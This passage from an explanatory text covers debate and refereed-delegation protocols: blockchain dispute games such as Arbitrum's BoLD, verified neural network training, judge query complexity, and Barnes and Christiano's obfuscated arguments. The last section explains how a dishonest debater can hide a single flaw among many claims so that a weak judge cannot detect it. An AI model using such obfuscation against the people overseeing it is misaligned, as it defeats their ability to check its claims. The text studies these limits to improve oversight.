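The same method works for the first section's PSPACE problem, whether a network of 100 towns has more than K three-colourings. Alice first states the exact number, which must be more than K. In each round, she takes the next town and states how many of the remaining colourings paint it red, blue and green. The judge checks that the three numbers add up to her previous count, and Bob picks one of the colours. After 100 rounds, his choices form one complete colouring, which Alice has claimed is either valid or invalid. The judge tests her claim by checking whether every road joins towns of different colours.

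The whole debate takes 200 additions besides this check. The judge can also use known facts about colourings. For example, swapping the colours of a valid colouring gives another valid one, so if the network has any roads, the total must be divisible by 6. The judge can therefore immediately reject an opening claim of 1,000,000 colourings, since 1,000,000 is not divisible by 6.

Irving and colleagues place such counting problems in a class called #P (pronounced "sharp P") and write that it lies strictly inside PSPACE (#P ⊊ PSPACE). But neither class can contain the other, because #P consists of functions that count the witnesses passing a polynomial-time check, while PSPACE consists of yes-or-no questions. We can instead compare PSPACE with P^#P, the class of yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time program can answer if it may ask for such counts. P^#P lies inside PSPACE, but nobody has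 proved that it is smaller. A proof would also show that P differs from PSPACE, because P lies inside P^#P.

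## Midpoint disputes over real computations

Two large blockchain networks, Arbitrum and Optimism, use midpoint debates to settle disagreements about what a program computed. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes an earlier academic version, in which a client with a weak computer gives the same job to several servers. This method, called refereed delegation, needs only one honest server, whereas a majority vote needs most of them to be honest. If two servers report different results, their computations must have diverged at some step. The client can find that step by repeatedly splitting the computation, then run only that step itself.

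In the midpoint debates so far, Alice wrote out whole configurations. A single configuration of a neural network with 8 billion 32-bit parameters takes at least 32 gigabytes. In practice, the players therefore state a short fingerprint of each configuration.

### Fingerprints that can be opened

A hash function turns a string of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash. The same input always has the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that share a hash.

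If Alice hashed a configuration in one go, the judge would need all of it to check anything about it. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, avoids this. Alice divides the configuration into pieces, hashes each piece, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left. This last hash, the root, is the fingerprint. With four pieces, the tree looks like this:

```
root (the fingerprint)
├── hash of the two below
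│   ├── hash of piece 1
│   └── hash of piece 2
└── hash of the two below
    ├── hash of piece 3
    └── hash of piece 4
```

To open piece 3, Alice gives the judge that piece, the hash of piece 4 and the hash that covers pieces 1 and 2. The judge computes the root from these and compares it with the fingerprint Alice stated earlier. For a configuration of about a million pieces, Alice sends the piece and 20 hashes, and the hashes take up 640 bytes.

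The judge can check a step of the computation in the same way. Suppose the step changes only piece 3. After Alice opens that piece, the judge runs the step, then computes a new root from the changed piece and the same two hashes. This root must equal the fingerprint Alice stated for the next configuration.

Bob sees only the fingerprints of Alice's midpoints. For a deterministic computation, he can run it himself and compare fingerprints at each midpoint to find which half to dispute. With a branching computation, he couldn't tell from a fingerprint which configuration Alice meant, so he might not know which half was false.

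Fingerprints also weaken the guarantee, because there are far more configurations than 256-bit strings, so some must share a fingerprint. The 2018 theorem allows players unlimited computing power. Such a player could find a different piece with the same hash, open the fingerprint to that piece, and make the judge accept a false step. With fingerprints, Bob's strategy works only against opponents who can't find such a piece.

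*Two protocols for delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2012) gives a one-round protocol for several servers, and its guarantee doesn't depend on their computing power. It covers a narrower range of computations, namely circuits that a machine with logarithmic memory can generate.

### Deposits and deadlines

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers that also run programs. Each computer repeats every step of a program, so computation there is expensive. Arbitrum runs its users' programs elsewhere and posts the claimed results to Ethereum, along with compressed records of the transactions. If anyone objects to a result, a program on Ethereum acts as the judge.

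*Arbitrum* (Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2018) described the first design. Alice posts a deposit and a claim about the result of N instructions. If Bob challenges the claim, he also posts a deposit, and they play the midpoint debate with a deadline for every move. Half of the loser's deposit goes to the winner and half to whoever runs the judge.

When one instruction is left, Alice has to prove her claim about it. If the instruction adds two numbers, she reveals the instruction and both numbers, and gives only hashes for the rest of the machine. The judge adds the numbers and computes the new fingerprint. Kalodner and colleagues designed the machine so that such a proof never exceeds a fixed size, however much memory the program uses.

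A player may also lose on purpose. Alice could post a false claim and have an accomplice challenge it and play badly. In the 2018 design, this gains her nothing, because the judge discards a challenged claim even if its defender wins. She would have to post it again, and an honest player could then challenge it. But this rule also lets a malicious challenger delay true claims indefinitely, though each debate costs the challenger at least half a deposit.

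An attacker may keep an honest player's moves off Ethereum for a time, and deadlines have to allow for this. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) cautiously assumes that it could last about a week in total. If each move had its own deadline, every deadline would have to include that week, and a liar could take a week over every move. The version of Arbitrum that went live in 2020 instead used chess clocks, which gave each player one time allowance for the whole debate. This allowance, called the challenge period, has to cover the week of blocked moves and a few hours of actual play. One debate could therefore last at most two challenge periods.

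Optimism, a similar network, also used chess clocks as of August 2026. It adds time when a player would otherwise have too little left to answer. Optimism's *Fault Dispute Game* explains that the players first narrow their disagreement to one block of transactions and then to one machine instruction. The extra time is twice as long when they switch to instructions, because the player must generate a record of the program's run before answering. Base's *Fault Dispute Game* describes the same game for another network.

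### Many false parties at once

In the 2020 version of Arbitrum, a party that lost a debate was eliminated, and each party could take part in only one debate at a time. An attacker with N accounts could exploit these rules by backing a false result with one account and the true result with the other N − 1. The account backing the false result would debate its accomplices first, and each of them would lose as slowly as possible. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that this delays the outcome by about 2N challenge periods, or about 20 weeks with ten accounts and one-week periods. Arbitrum therefore let only an approved group of parties take part.

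Holding all the debates at once would remove the delay, but with M honest parties and N dishonest ones, there could be M × N debates, and every honest party would need its own deposit. Honest parties couldn't rely on one another, because a party that backed the true result might be an accomplice who would lose on purpose.

An accomplice who defends a true result can lose by naming a false midpoint or by letting the clock run out. BoLD, which replaced the 2020 version of the protocol, prevents both by having each party commit to the whole computation at the start. The party fingerprints every configuration and builds a second hash tree over these fingerprints. Every later midpoint must match the root of this second tree. A party that starts with the correct history can't make a false move later unless it can forge hashes, so anyone can safely make the remaining moves if Bob stalls or goes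 offline.

With this change, a dispute takes at most two challenge periods, regardless of how many false claims there are. But the honest side may have to answer all of them, so its fees grow in proportion to their number.

Cartesi, another project, holds a knockout tournament between the claims. Its fees grow only with the logarithm of the number of false claims, but the tournament takes longer. For eight false claims and a one-week period, Alvarez and colleagues, who designed BoLD, estimate that Cartesi takes at least five weeks in the worst case, compared with two for BoLD. They estimate 16 weeks if Cartesi works in two levels, first comparing long stretches of the computation and then the steps within one of them. For the two-level estimate, they had to fill in details that Cartesi's paper left out.

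Tournaments are still under development. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (Lerner and Futoransky, 2025) proposes one in which the honest party uses its winnings to pay for later rounds, so the money it needs at the start doesn't grow with the number of challengers. For N operators, the parties must sign on the order of N² transactions in advance, which Lerner and Futoransky consider practical for a thousand operators or more.

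### One dispute on Arbitrum, with its numbers

According to Arbitrum, BoLD has been running on its main network, Arbitrum One, since 12 February 2025. Suppose Alice posts a false claim about the blocks since the last confirmed result, and Bob posts the correct one. The limits below come from Arbitrum's technical guide, *BoLD*. The bonds are deposits in ETH, Ethereum's currency.

| What they compare | Maximum number | Halvings | Bond for each side |
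|---|---|---|---|
| blocks | 2²⁶ | 26 | 3,600 ETH |
| stretches of 2²³ instructions within one block | 2¹⁹ | 19 | 555 ETH |
| single instructions within one stretch | 2²³ | 23 | 79 ETH |

Alice and Bob halve their histories until they reach the first block on which they disagree. They then do the same for the stretches within that block and for the instructions within one stretch. At most 68 halvings narrow as many as 2⁶⁸ instructions, or about 3 × 10²⁰, to one. (Another Arbitrum page gives the maximum as 2⁶⁹, but the three levels multiply to 2⁶⁸.) Ethereum runs that instruction, and Alice loses.

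Without the middle level, the players would halve a block's instructions directly, and BoLD would require a hash for every configuration. One block can have 2⁴² instructions, so at 32 bytes per hash, the hashes would fill about 140 terabytes. (Arbitrum gives a figure of 4.35 terabytes, which is only about one byte per hash.) With the middle level, each side needs at most 2¹⁹ + 2²³ hashes for the block, or about 8.9 million.

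After Bob wins the last step, the judge still waits before accepting his claim. Each claim has a timer that runs only while the claim has no rival, and the judge accepts the claim once its timer reaches 6.4 days, including time passed up from the smaller claims below it. Having lost, Alice has no moves left to stop Bob's timer. Arbitrum rounds the period to a week and says a dispute opened at the last moment can delay a result by up to 14 days in total.

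The bonds for all three levels add up to 4,234 ETH per side, or about $10.8 million at the October 2024 price. They are this high because a dispute delays every withdrawal from Arbitrum to Ethereum. In October 2024, users had about $3.4 billion on Arbitrum, and at 5% interest, a week's delay would have cost them about $3.27 million.

The bonds are also larger at the upper levels because an attacker who makes many false claims at one level can force the honest side to place as many bonds at the level below, without placing any there themselves. Arbitrum chose the amounts so that an attacker would have to spend $6.46 for every dollar the defenders spend, even when Ethereum's fees are very high. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 would have required an opening bond of a million ETH. Honest players get their bonds back, and people who can't afford one alone can pool their money.

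The protocol still needs at least one honest party to check the results. Checking costs money, and if everyone expects someone else to do it, perhaps nobody will. Arbitrum acknowledges that its rules don't reward checking. It has proposed a fee for those who put up a bond and post correct results, but this would pay them for posting results rather than for checking other people's.

Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* lets readers replay disputes that took place on a test network. In August 2026, Arbitrum was preparing to add cryptographic proofs that a computation ran correctly. With a valid proof and the agreement of a committee, the judge could accept a result within hours. Without a proof, the existing procedure would apply, including the dispute game. Arbitrum One will adopt the change only if the organisation that governs it votes in favour.

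### Training a neural network

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted refereed delegation to machine learning. A client pays two companies to train the same neural network from the same starting point on the same data. If their results differ, a referee with a much weaker computer decides between them.

The referee first looks for the training step at which the two runs first differ. Hashing the network after every step would be slow, since each hash takes about 15 seconds for a model with 8 billion parameters, so the trainers save and hash only a few checkpoints. Suppose a run has 8,000 steps and each trainer sends 20 hashes, one for every 400 steps. The referee finds the first pair that differs, and the trainers rerun the 400 steps leading up to it with 20 new checkpoints. The referee compares hashes again, and the trainers rerun the 20 steps in dispute with a checkpoint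 after each. They then rerun the single disputed step to record its details, so each trainer repeats 421 steps, or about 5% of the work.

Next, the referee finds the first operation within that step on which the trainers disagree, such as a matrix multiplication. Each trainer lists all the step's operations with hashes of their inputs and outputs. The root of a hash tree over this list must equal the fingerprint the trainer gave for the step, so neither trainer can change its claims between the two stages.

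If the trainers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee checks the client's description of the network. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to something both accepted earlier, such as the checkpoint before the step. The referee has to run the operation only if they agree on what it is and on its inputs but disagree on its output. Running one operation takes roughly a hundredth of the resources needed to run the network.

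An honest trainer always wins. If both trainers are dishonest, the referee exposes one and accepts the other's wrong result. The client pays for the training twice, but according to Arun and colleagues, proving the training cryptographically would cost at least 10,000 times as much as doing it.

### When two honest parties disagree

All of these protocols assume that everyone who runs a computation correctly gets exactly the same result. This assumption often fails for neural networks because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

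Different models of graphics processor (GPU) split long sums into parts differently. Two honest trainers can therefore produce networks that differ in a few last digits, and their fingerprints then don't match at all. The dispute would narrow to an operation that both had carried out properly, and the referee would rule against any trainer whose rounding differed from its own.

Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that fixes the order of the additions. Each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum, so the GPU can compute many entries at once, as long as it adds the terms of each in a set order. RepOps also makes the random numbers used in training reproducible. The table shows how much longer RepOps took than standard software.

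| Model | GPU | Running the model | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama (1 billion) | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama (1 billion) | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama (8 billion) | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

For the 1-billion-parameter model on the A100, two trainers using RepOps would together take about 3.3 times as long as one trainer using standard software. However, the 2025 version supports only 32-bit arithmetic and one GPU per trainer, while developers usually train large models on many GPUs.

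Srivastava, Arora and Boneh instead compute in higher precision and record how certain results were rounded, so that others can round them the same way. Arun and colleagues report that this slows training less, but produces 18 megabytes of records per step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The method also fails if a hardware difference is too large for the extra digits to absorb.

Blockchain networks can choose a machine whose instructions have only one possible result. Arbitrum translates its software into WebAssembly, a standard instruction set, and the judge on Ethereum runs the disputed instruction in the same format. But a bug could make the judge compute a different result from honest players and give the win to a liar. Optimism delays the payment of bonds after a dispute, which gives the operators time to correct such an error.

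## How much of the transcript the judge has to read

In most of the debates so far, the judge reads the whole transcript. That takes polynomial time, which is enough for the theorem, but a person might not get through even the 100,100 bits of a midpoint debate about 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The judge can read far less, because the debaters can do most of the judge's work and check each other.

### Following three statements at a time

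Irving and colleagues remarked in 2018 that debates can still decide all of PSPACE when the judge follows only three statements at a time. A novice can judge Go this way, by checking one move at a time and then counting the score.

The midpoint debate shows why such local checks are enough. In its usual form, the judge has to remember the two ends of the disputed stretch, which may come from statements many rounds apart. Suppose instead that each of Alice's statements contains the start c, the midpoint m and the end d of the current stretch. Her next statement must then start at c and end at m if Bob disputes the first half, or start at m and end at d if he disputes the second. The judge can check this from two consecutive statements by Alice and Bob's choice between them, and Alice loses if she miscopies. If she never does, the judge checks the single step identified by her last statement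 and Bob's last choice.

With 1,000-bit configurations and 100 rounds, the transcript grows to 300,100 bits. The judge needs little memory because it looks at no more than 6,001 bits at a time, but it still reads the whole transcript. But Bob knows where Alice miscopied, if she did, so he can point to that place at the end of the debate, and the judge can ignore the rest.

### The parity of a million bits

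Suppose the question is whether a string of a million bits contains an odd number of 1s. A judge working alone has to read every bit, since flipping any one of them changes the answer.

In a debate, Alice writes one bit for each position in the string: 1 if the number of 1s up to and including that position is odd, and 0 if it is even. Bob then names one position, which takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits, Alice's entry at that position, her entry just before it, and the input bit at that position, for a total of 23 bits. The two entries should differ exactly when the input bit is 1, and Bob wins if Alice has broken this rule. He also wins if he names the last position and Alice's entry there is 0, because she has then conceded that the total is even. Otherwise, Alice wins.

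If the total is odd, Alice can write a correct record, and Bob has no mistake to point to. If it is even, either her last entry is 0 or her record contains a mistake. The first wrong entry doesn't fit the correct one before it, so Bob can point to it.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the *debate query complexity* (DQC) of a problem as the smallest number of bits that a judge has to read to decide it. For a fixed input length n, let f be the function that gives the answer, 0 or 1, for every n-bit input. In each round of a debate, each player writes one bit. The judge may read bits of the input and the transcript in any order, choosing each one based on those already read. DQC(f) is the smallest ℓ such that some debate decides f with a judge who never reads more than ℓ bits. The definition does not limit the number of rounds or the computing power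 of the players or the judge.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write in one place that the debaters don't know the input, and in another that both see it. Their proofs work only if the debaters see it. The judge sends the debaters no messages, so two honest debaters who didn't know the input would write the same transcript every time. The judge would then have to work out the answer from the input alone, which for parity means reading all million bits.

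### Checking the judge's own computation

In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this method of pointing straight to a mistake for every problem in P. The 2026 paper applies the method to the judge's own computation, which is always short enough to write out, because a PSPACE computation may be too long.

1. For inputs of length n, the designer writes the judge as a circuit of m gates with at most two inputs each. The circuit reads the input and the transcript and outputs 1 if Alice wins. A polynomial-time judge gives a circuit with polynomially many gates.
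2. Alice and Bob hold the original debate.
3. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
4. Bob writes the number of one gate, which takes log m bits. (Logarithms here are to base 2, rounded up where they count bits.)
5. The judge reads that number, Alice's value for the gate, and the values of its two inputs. These may be other gates, bits of the input x or bits of the original transcript.
6. Bob wins if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if he has named the output gate and Alice's value for it is 0. Otherwise, Alice wins.

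The judge reads log(m) + 3 bits. In the paper, the debater who argues for "no" writes out the gates, but the two roles are interchangeable.

The four-variable formula from earlier sections needs seven gates. Suppose the players have chosen 1, 0, 0, 0, which makes the second clause false, and Alice tries to hide this.

| Gate | Computes | Correct value | Alice writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ ∨ x₂ | 1 | 1 |
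| 2 | x₂ ∨ x₃ | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | x₁ ∨ ¬x₄ | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | gate 1 ∧ gate 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | gate 3 ∧ gate 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | gate 5 ∧ gate 6 | 0 | 1 |

Bob names gate 2. The judge finds that Alice wrote 1 there although x₂ and x₃ are both 0, so Bob wins. He would lose if he named gate 5 or gate 7, because their values, though wrong, follow from the other values Alice wrote.

In this example the judge reads six bits, more than the four in the original transcript, so the method saves reading only in larger debates. The method also doesn't correct mistakes in the original debate. Alice loses because she chose x₃ = 0, even though the formula is true.

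If the answer is yes, Alice wins the original debate and then writes the correct value of every gate, so Bob can't find a fault. If the answer is no, Bob wins the original debate, so the correct output is 0. Alice then either writes 0 for the output gate, in which case Bob names that gate, or gets some gate wrong. If she gets one wrong, Bob names the first wrong gate, because its value doesn't follow from its inputs.

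Repeating the trick on the new judge doesn't reduce the number of bits read, because a judge who reads ℓ bits may need a circuit of about 2^ℓ gates, and checking that circuit takes ℓ + 3 bits.

For shallow circuits, the judge can read slightly fewer bits by using the circuit game from the section on alternating machines. In that game, Alice and Bob walk from the output gate back to an input, and the judge reads one bit per level and one bit of the input. To find out whether a million bits include a 1, the judge reads 21 bits in the circuit game and 23 when checking a single gate. But for a circuit with n² gates and n levels, the circuit game takes n + 1 bits and the gate check about 2 log n.

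### Why O(log n) bits give exactly PSPACE/poly

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}.

PSPACE/poly, as before, is PSPACE with *advice*, extra information of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the input.

The theorem needs advice because DQC allows a different judge for each input length, with any information built in. For example, let the answer for every input of length n be yes if the nth computer program halts, and no if it runs forever. No algorithm can decide this problem, but the judge for each length can have the right answer built in, so it doesn't need to read anything.

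One half of the theorem follows from the gate check. Every problem in PSPACE/poly has a debate of polynomial length with a judging circuit of at most nᶜ gates, for some constant c. The judge therefore needs to read at most c log n + 3 bits.

For the other half, suppose the judge reads at most a log n bits, for some constant a. The first place the judge looks is fixed, the second depends on the first bit read, the third on the first two bits, and so on. The judge therefore looks at fewer than nᵃ different places over all possible runs.

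The debate may still be extremely long, so the proof removes every round in which the judge reads neither player's bit. A player's later moves may depend on what the opponent wrote in such a round, so the player with the winning strategy can pretend that the opponent wrote 0. This works because the strategy wins against every opponent, including one who wrote 0.

At most nᵃ rounds remain. A polynomial-length table can list where the judge looks after each sequence of answers and the resulting verdict. With this table as advice, a polynomial-time judge can decide the shortened debate, so the problem is in PSPACE/poly.

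### How little the judge can read

The same count gives a lower bound on ℓ. A judge who reads at most ℓ bits can look at no more than 2^ℓ − 1 places over all possible runs. If one bit of the input is not among them, changing it can't affect who wins. So if the answer depends on every bit of the input, ℓ must be greater than log n. For a million-bit input, the judge must read at least 20 bits, so the parity debate, where the judge reads 23, is close to the best possible.

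Letting the judge toss coins hardly reduces how much it has to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge that may be wrong with probability up to 1/3 still has to read at least log n − 3 bits, or 17 for a million-bit input.

For each position i, the proof uses two inputs that differ only in bit i but have different answers. Alice plays her winning strategy for the input whose answer is yes, and Bob plays his for the input whose answer is no. The resulting transcript is a possible debate on either input, and the honest player plays correctly in both cases, so the judge can determine which side should win only by reading bit i.

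A judge without coins who reads fewer than log n − 3 bits can look at fewer than n/8 of the input positions. For at least 7/8 of the pairs, this judge gives the same verdict on both inputs and is wrong on one of them. Its error rate over all the inputs is therefore at least 7/16, which is more than 1/3. A judge with coins is a random mixture of judges without coins, so it does no better on average.

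### The figure of 20 bits

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' construction, the number of queries the judge needs depends on the size of the judge's circuit. They conclude that around 20 queries are enough for an input of a million bits, whatever the complexity of the problem, but 20 is the lower bound.

| Gates in the judge's circuit | Bits read when n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| n | 23 |
| n² | 43 |
| n³ | 63 |
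| n¹⁰ | 203 |

A judging circuit of n² gates is realistic. According to Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, a problem that needs S bits of memory has a debate whose judging circuit has about S² gates, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the problem needs only as much memory as its input takes up, S is about n, so the judge would have to read about 43 bits. TQBF has judging circuits of size proportional to n, but translating another problem into TQBF can make the input about S² long.

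No construction could bring every problem down to 20 bits. Specifying a yes-or-no question that depends only on the first 64 bits of the input takes 2⁶⁴ bits, one answer for each possible string. Across all the values the judge might see, a judge who reads at most 57 bits has fewer than 2⁵⁷ points at which to choose the next bit, and about 60 bits per point are enough to describe the judge completely. That is less than 2⁶³ bits, so there are far fewer such judges than questions. Almost all of these questions therefore require the judge to read at least 58 bits even with a debate, although the judge could answer any of them without one by reading 64. The same count for larger n shows that no single multiple of log n is enough for all of PSPACE/poly.

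Proving that a *particular* problem needs many bits is much harder. If some problem in NP had a DQC of at least log n + 6, which is 26 bits for a million-bit input, the gate check would imply that its circuits need at least 8n gates. That would exceed the best known lower bound for an explicit problem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues give as about 5n.

### What the count leaves out

DQC counts only the bits the judge reads, not the bits the debaters write. If the judging circuit has n² gates and the input is a million bits long, Alice has to write 10¹² gate values, which fill 125 gigabytes. The judge reads at most three of those values, plus the 40 bits that give the number of the gate being checked.

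The debaters' work doesn't count either. Writing out the gates and finding a wrong one are much easier than playing the original debate well, which may take far more than polynomial time.

The measure also doesn't reflect how hard a bit is to understand. A machine can look up gate 640,000,000,000, find its two inputs and apply a rule, but the value of that gate may mean nothing to a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that the human effort grows only with log n, but their argument requires someone to write the person's judgement as a circuit in advance. If that is possible, a computer that evaluates a billion gates per second can run the whole circuit of 10¹² gates in about 17 minutes, without a person's help. Reading few bits is most useful when each one takes a lot of work to obtain, for example because a person has to investigate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it is an open question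 whether debates between actual language models can be judged with so few queries.

### Random spot checks

Decades earlier, *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) had shown that the judge needs to read only a constant number of transcript bits. The judge knows the whole input, tosses O(log n) coins after the debate, and uses only the input and the coins to choose which bits to read. If the answer is yes, Alice has a strategy that always wins. If it is no, Bob can keep her chance of winning to at most 1/2, and the judge can reduce it further by checking more bits. Debates of this kind decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

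This doesn't contradict the lower bound of log n − 3, because Condon and colleagues don't count the bits of the input. The coins also replace the gate number that Bob had to write and the judge had to read. Without coins, a judge who chooses a constant number of transcript bits in advance can decide only the problems in P.

In an ordinary formula game, if a formula has a million clauses and Bob can make only one of them false, a judge who checks a few random clauses will almost certainly miss it. But the 1995 result implies that one can translate every PSPACE problem into formulas with a wide gap. If the answer is yes, Alice can make every clause true. If it is no, Bob can make at least a fixed share of them false. If that share were 1%, checking 69 random clauses of three literals would find a false one half the time. The judge would read at most 207 bits of the transcript, however long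 the formula.

The proof starts with a debate in which the judge reads a constant number of whole statements. Each statement is a tree of moves in the formula game, containing the lines of play the opponent has proposed and the speaker's replies. An honest player never takes back a reply, so their trees only grow. The judge reads each player's last tree and finds the one line of play they share. If that line sets every variable, the judge evaluates the formula.

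If it stops early, someone has stalled or changed an answer. The judge then picks one of Alice's earlier statements at random, reads it and Bob's statement just before it, and compares both with the final trees. With 100 variables and 1,003 statements, the judge chooses among 500 such pairs. When the formula is false and Bob is honest, Alice wins on at most 99 of them, so she wins by stalling at most 19.8% of the time.

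The players write in an error-correcting code, in which any two different statements differ in a large share of their bits, so that the judge can read a few bits instead of whole statements. Alice ends the debate with a probabilistically checkable proof that the original judge would have let her win. In such a proof, a few randomly chosen bits are enough to expose a false claim with constant probability. If Bob has encoded one of his statements badly, Alice can prove that instead.

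This repetition and encoding make the debate much longer. Drucker shortened it to the size of the original judging circuit, up to logarithmic factors, by using codes designed for two-way conversations over a noisy line. With these codes, players don't have to repeat all the earlier moves at every turn.

### Judges who read everything but remember little

A judge can also use less memory instead of reading less. *The Complexity of Debate Checking*, by Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz, studies judges who read the transcript once from beginning to end. The table shows what these judges can decide when both players see everything.

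| Judge's memory | Coin tosses | Problems decided |
|---|---|---|
| constant | none | those a machine with constant memory can decide alone |
| constant | constant number | P |
| logarithmic | none | P |
| logarithmic, with polynomial time | O(log n) | PSPACE |

The judge who follows three statements at a time doesn't need to flip coins, because those statements can have polynomial length. If the judge had only logarithmic memory and no coins, it couldn't compare two configurations of that size, and the debates would decide only problems in P.

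*Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) improved the second row of the table. Its debate simulates an alternating machine that has several reading heads on the input but only a fixed number of internal states. Such machines decide exactly the problems in P. At each step, Alice reports what every head reads, and the judge secretly follows one head to check her reports.

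In the earlier version, a lie that the judge missed could make the simulation run forever. Gezer lets Bob concede a round as soon as Alice lies. If the judge was following the wrong head, a new round starts with a new secret choice. When the correct answer is no, Alice therefore has to get away with a lie in every round to win. With four heads, her chance of doing so is at most 3/4 in each round and below 1% over seventeen rounds, which take 34 coin tosses for inputs of any length.

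## What the honest debater has to compute

The 2018 theorem does not limit how much computation the debaters may use, so a winning strategy may exist that a person or a trained model cannot carry out.

### Playing well is as hard as answering

Suppose a program takes any position in the formula game and returns a winning move whenever the player to move has one. (If there is none, it may return anything.) If this program plays both sides of the game on a formula with k variables, the player who can force a win at the start can still force one after every move. That player therefore wins, and the judge's verdict shows whether the formula is true. This takes k calls to the program and one evaluation of the formula.

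If the program ran in polynomial time, TQBF would be in P, and so would every other problem in PSPACE. Finding winning moves is therefore PSPACE-hard. Even a program that played only Alice's side well would be enough, because it could play Bob's side once we swapped ∃ and ∀ and negated the rest of the formula.

In a midpoint debate about a computation of T steps, Alice first runs the machine for T steps to find out whether her claim is true. If she saved nothing, she then needs another T/2 steps to find the configuration halfway through, T/4 to find the midpoint of the disputed half, and so on. These reruns add up to less than T steps. Bob does about the same amount of work, since he has to compute the correct midpoint in each round and compare it with hers. So 2T steps are enough for either player, which is feasible if T is a million but not if T is 2¹⁰⁰.

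A debater who knows a shortcut can do better. In the earlier example, where each step replaces x with the remainder of 3x + 1 when divided by 17, the number after t steps is the remainder of 10 × 3ᵗ − 9. For t = 2¹⁰⁰, a debater can find the remainder of 3ᵗ by starting with 3 and squaring a hundred times, keeping only the remainder each time. But unless P equals PSPACE, some computations that use polynomial memory have no shortcut that runs in polynomial time.

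### One flaw among many parts

A debater can also face more work than they can do on an easy question, if the opponent chooses how to argue. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* in 2020. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither knows which.

In their simplest example, Alice claims that RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit product of two large primes, is prime. Bob knows she is wrong because fast tests can recognise a composite number without finding its factors. Alice then divides the possible divisors up to the number's square root into two ranges and claims that neither contains a divisor. One of these two claims is false. If Bob could always tell which, he could find the divisor by repeating the split about a thousand times, but nobody knows a practical way to find the divisors of numbers of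 this kind.

The same trick works in pure logic. To defend any claim X, Alice picks a statement B whose truth neither debater can determine, and replaces X with two claims:

1. B → X
2. (B → X) → X

If X is true, both claims are true. If X is false, exactly one is false, the first if B is true and the second if B is false. She can then split each claim again with a new statement. Ten rounds of splitting give 1,024 claims, and if X is false, exactly one of them is false.

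Suppose an argument has N parts and a single flaw, and Bob can only guess where it is. If he picks a part directly, he finds the flaw with probability 1/N. Repeated halving gives him the same chance. With 1,024 parts, he must guess the correct half ten times in a row, which has probability 1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024. Alice therefore wins 99.9% of debates about a false claim when her argument has 1,024 parts. Bob would need 710 debates, with a fresh guess each time, to have an even chance of exposing the flaw at least once.

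The judge learns almost nothing from such a debate. Suppose the judge initially thinks Alice is as likely to be right as wrong. She always wins if she is right, but she also wins 1,023 times in 1,024 if she is wrong. Her win therefore raises the probability that she is right from 50% to only 50.02%.

The theorem still holds, because it guarantees the right winner only under optimal play, and a Bob who guesses isn't playing optimally. A Bob with unlimited computing power would find the divisor of RSA-2048, dispute the right range every time and win.

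Barnes and Christiano don't expect the RSA example itself to cause trouble, since Bob might convince the judge that finding a factor is much harder than running a primality test. They were more worried by what happened when people debated physics questions. They thought they could construct, for every question they were studying, an obfuscated argument that a judge couldn't tell from an honest one.

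Honest arguments were long too. Two that the researchers had written out less than halfway contained around 30 claims each. The largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which the researchers considered unreasonable to expect. According to a reply in the comments, they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the dishonest arguments, so better-prepared opponents might do better.

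Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, debate can be trusted only for conclusions in MA, a version of NP in which the checker may use randomness and occasionally err. They thought a judge could still trust arguments short enough for a debater to find any flaw, and arguments robust enough to remain correct unless they have many flaws. Later protocols use both kinds.

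### Doubly-efficient debate

In the RSA example, the question was easy, and Bob got into difficulty only because Alice chose an argument that he couldn't check. In the 2023 protocols by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice doesn't get to choose the argument. The rules specify a machine M that computes the answer, and the debate is about what happens when M runs. If M is a primality test, Bob can run it himself. He then knows what every step should be, so he can find a false one however well Alice hid it.

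Some steps may require a person's opinion, such as whether a clause in a contract is ambiguous. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that M can query with a yes-or-no question and that returns the answer in one step. The debaters use the oracle too, but in practice they would predict a person's answers, and only the judge's questions would go to actual people.

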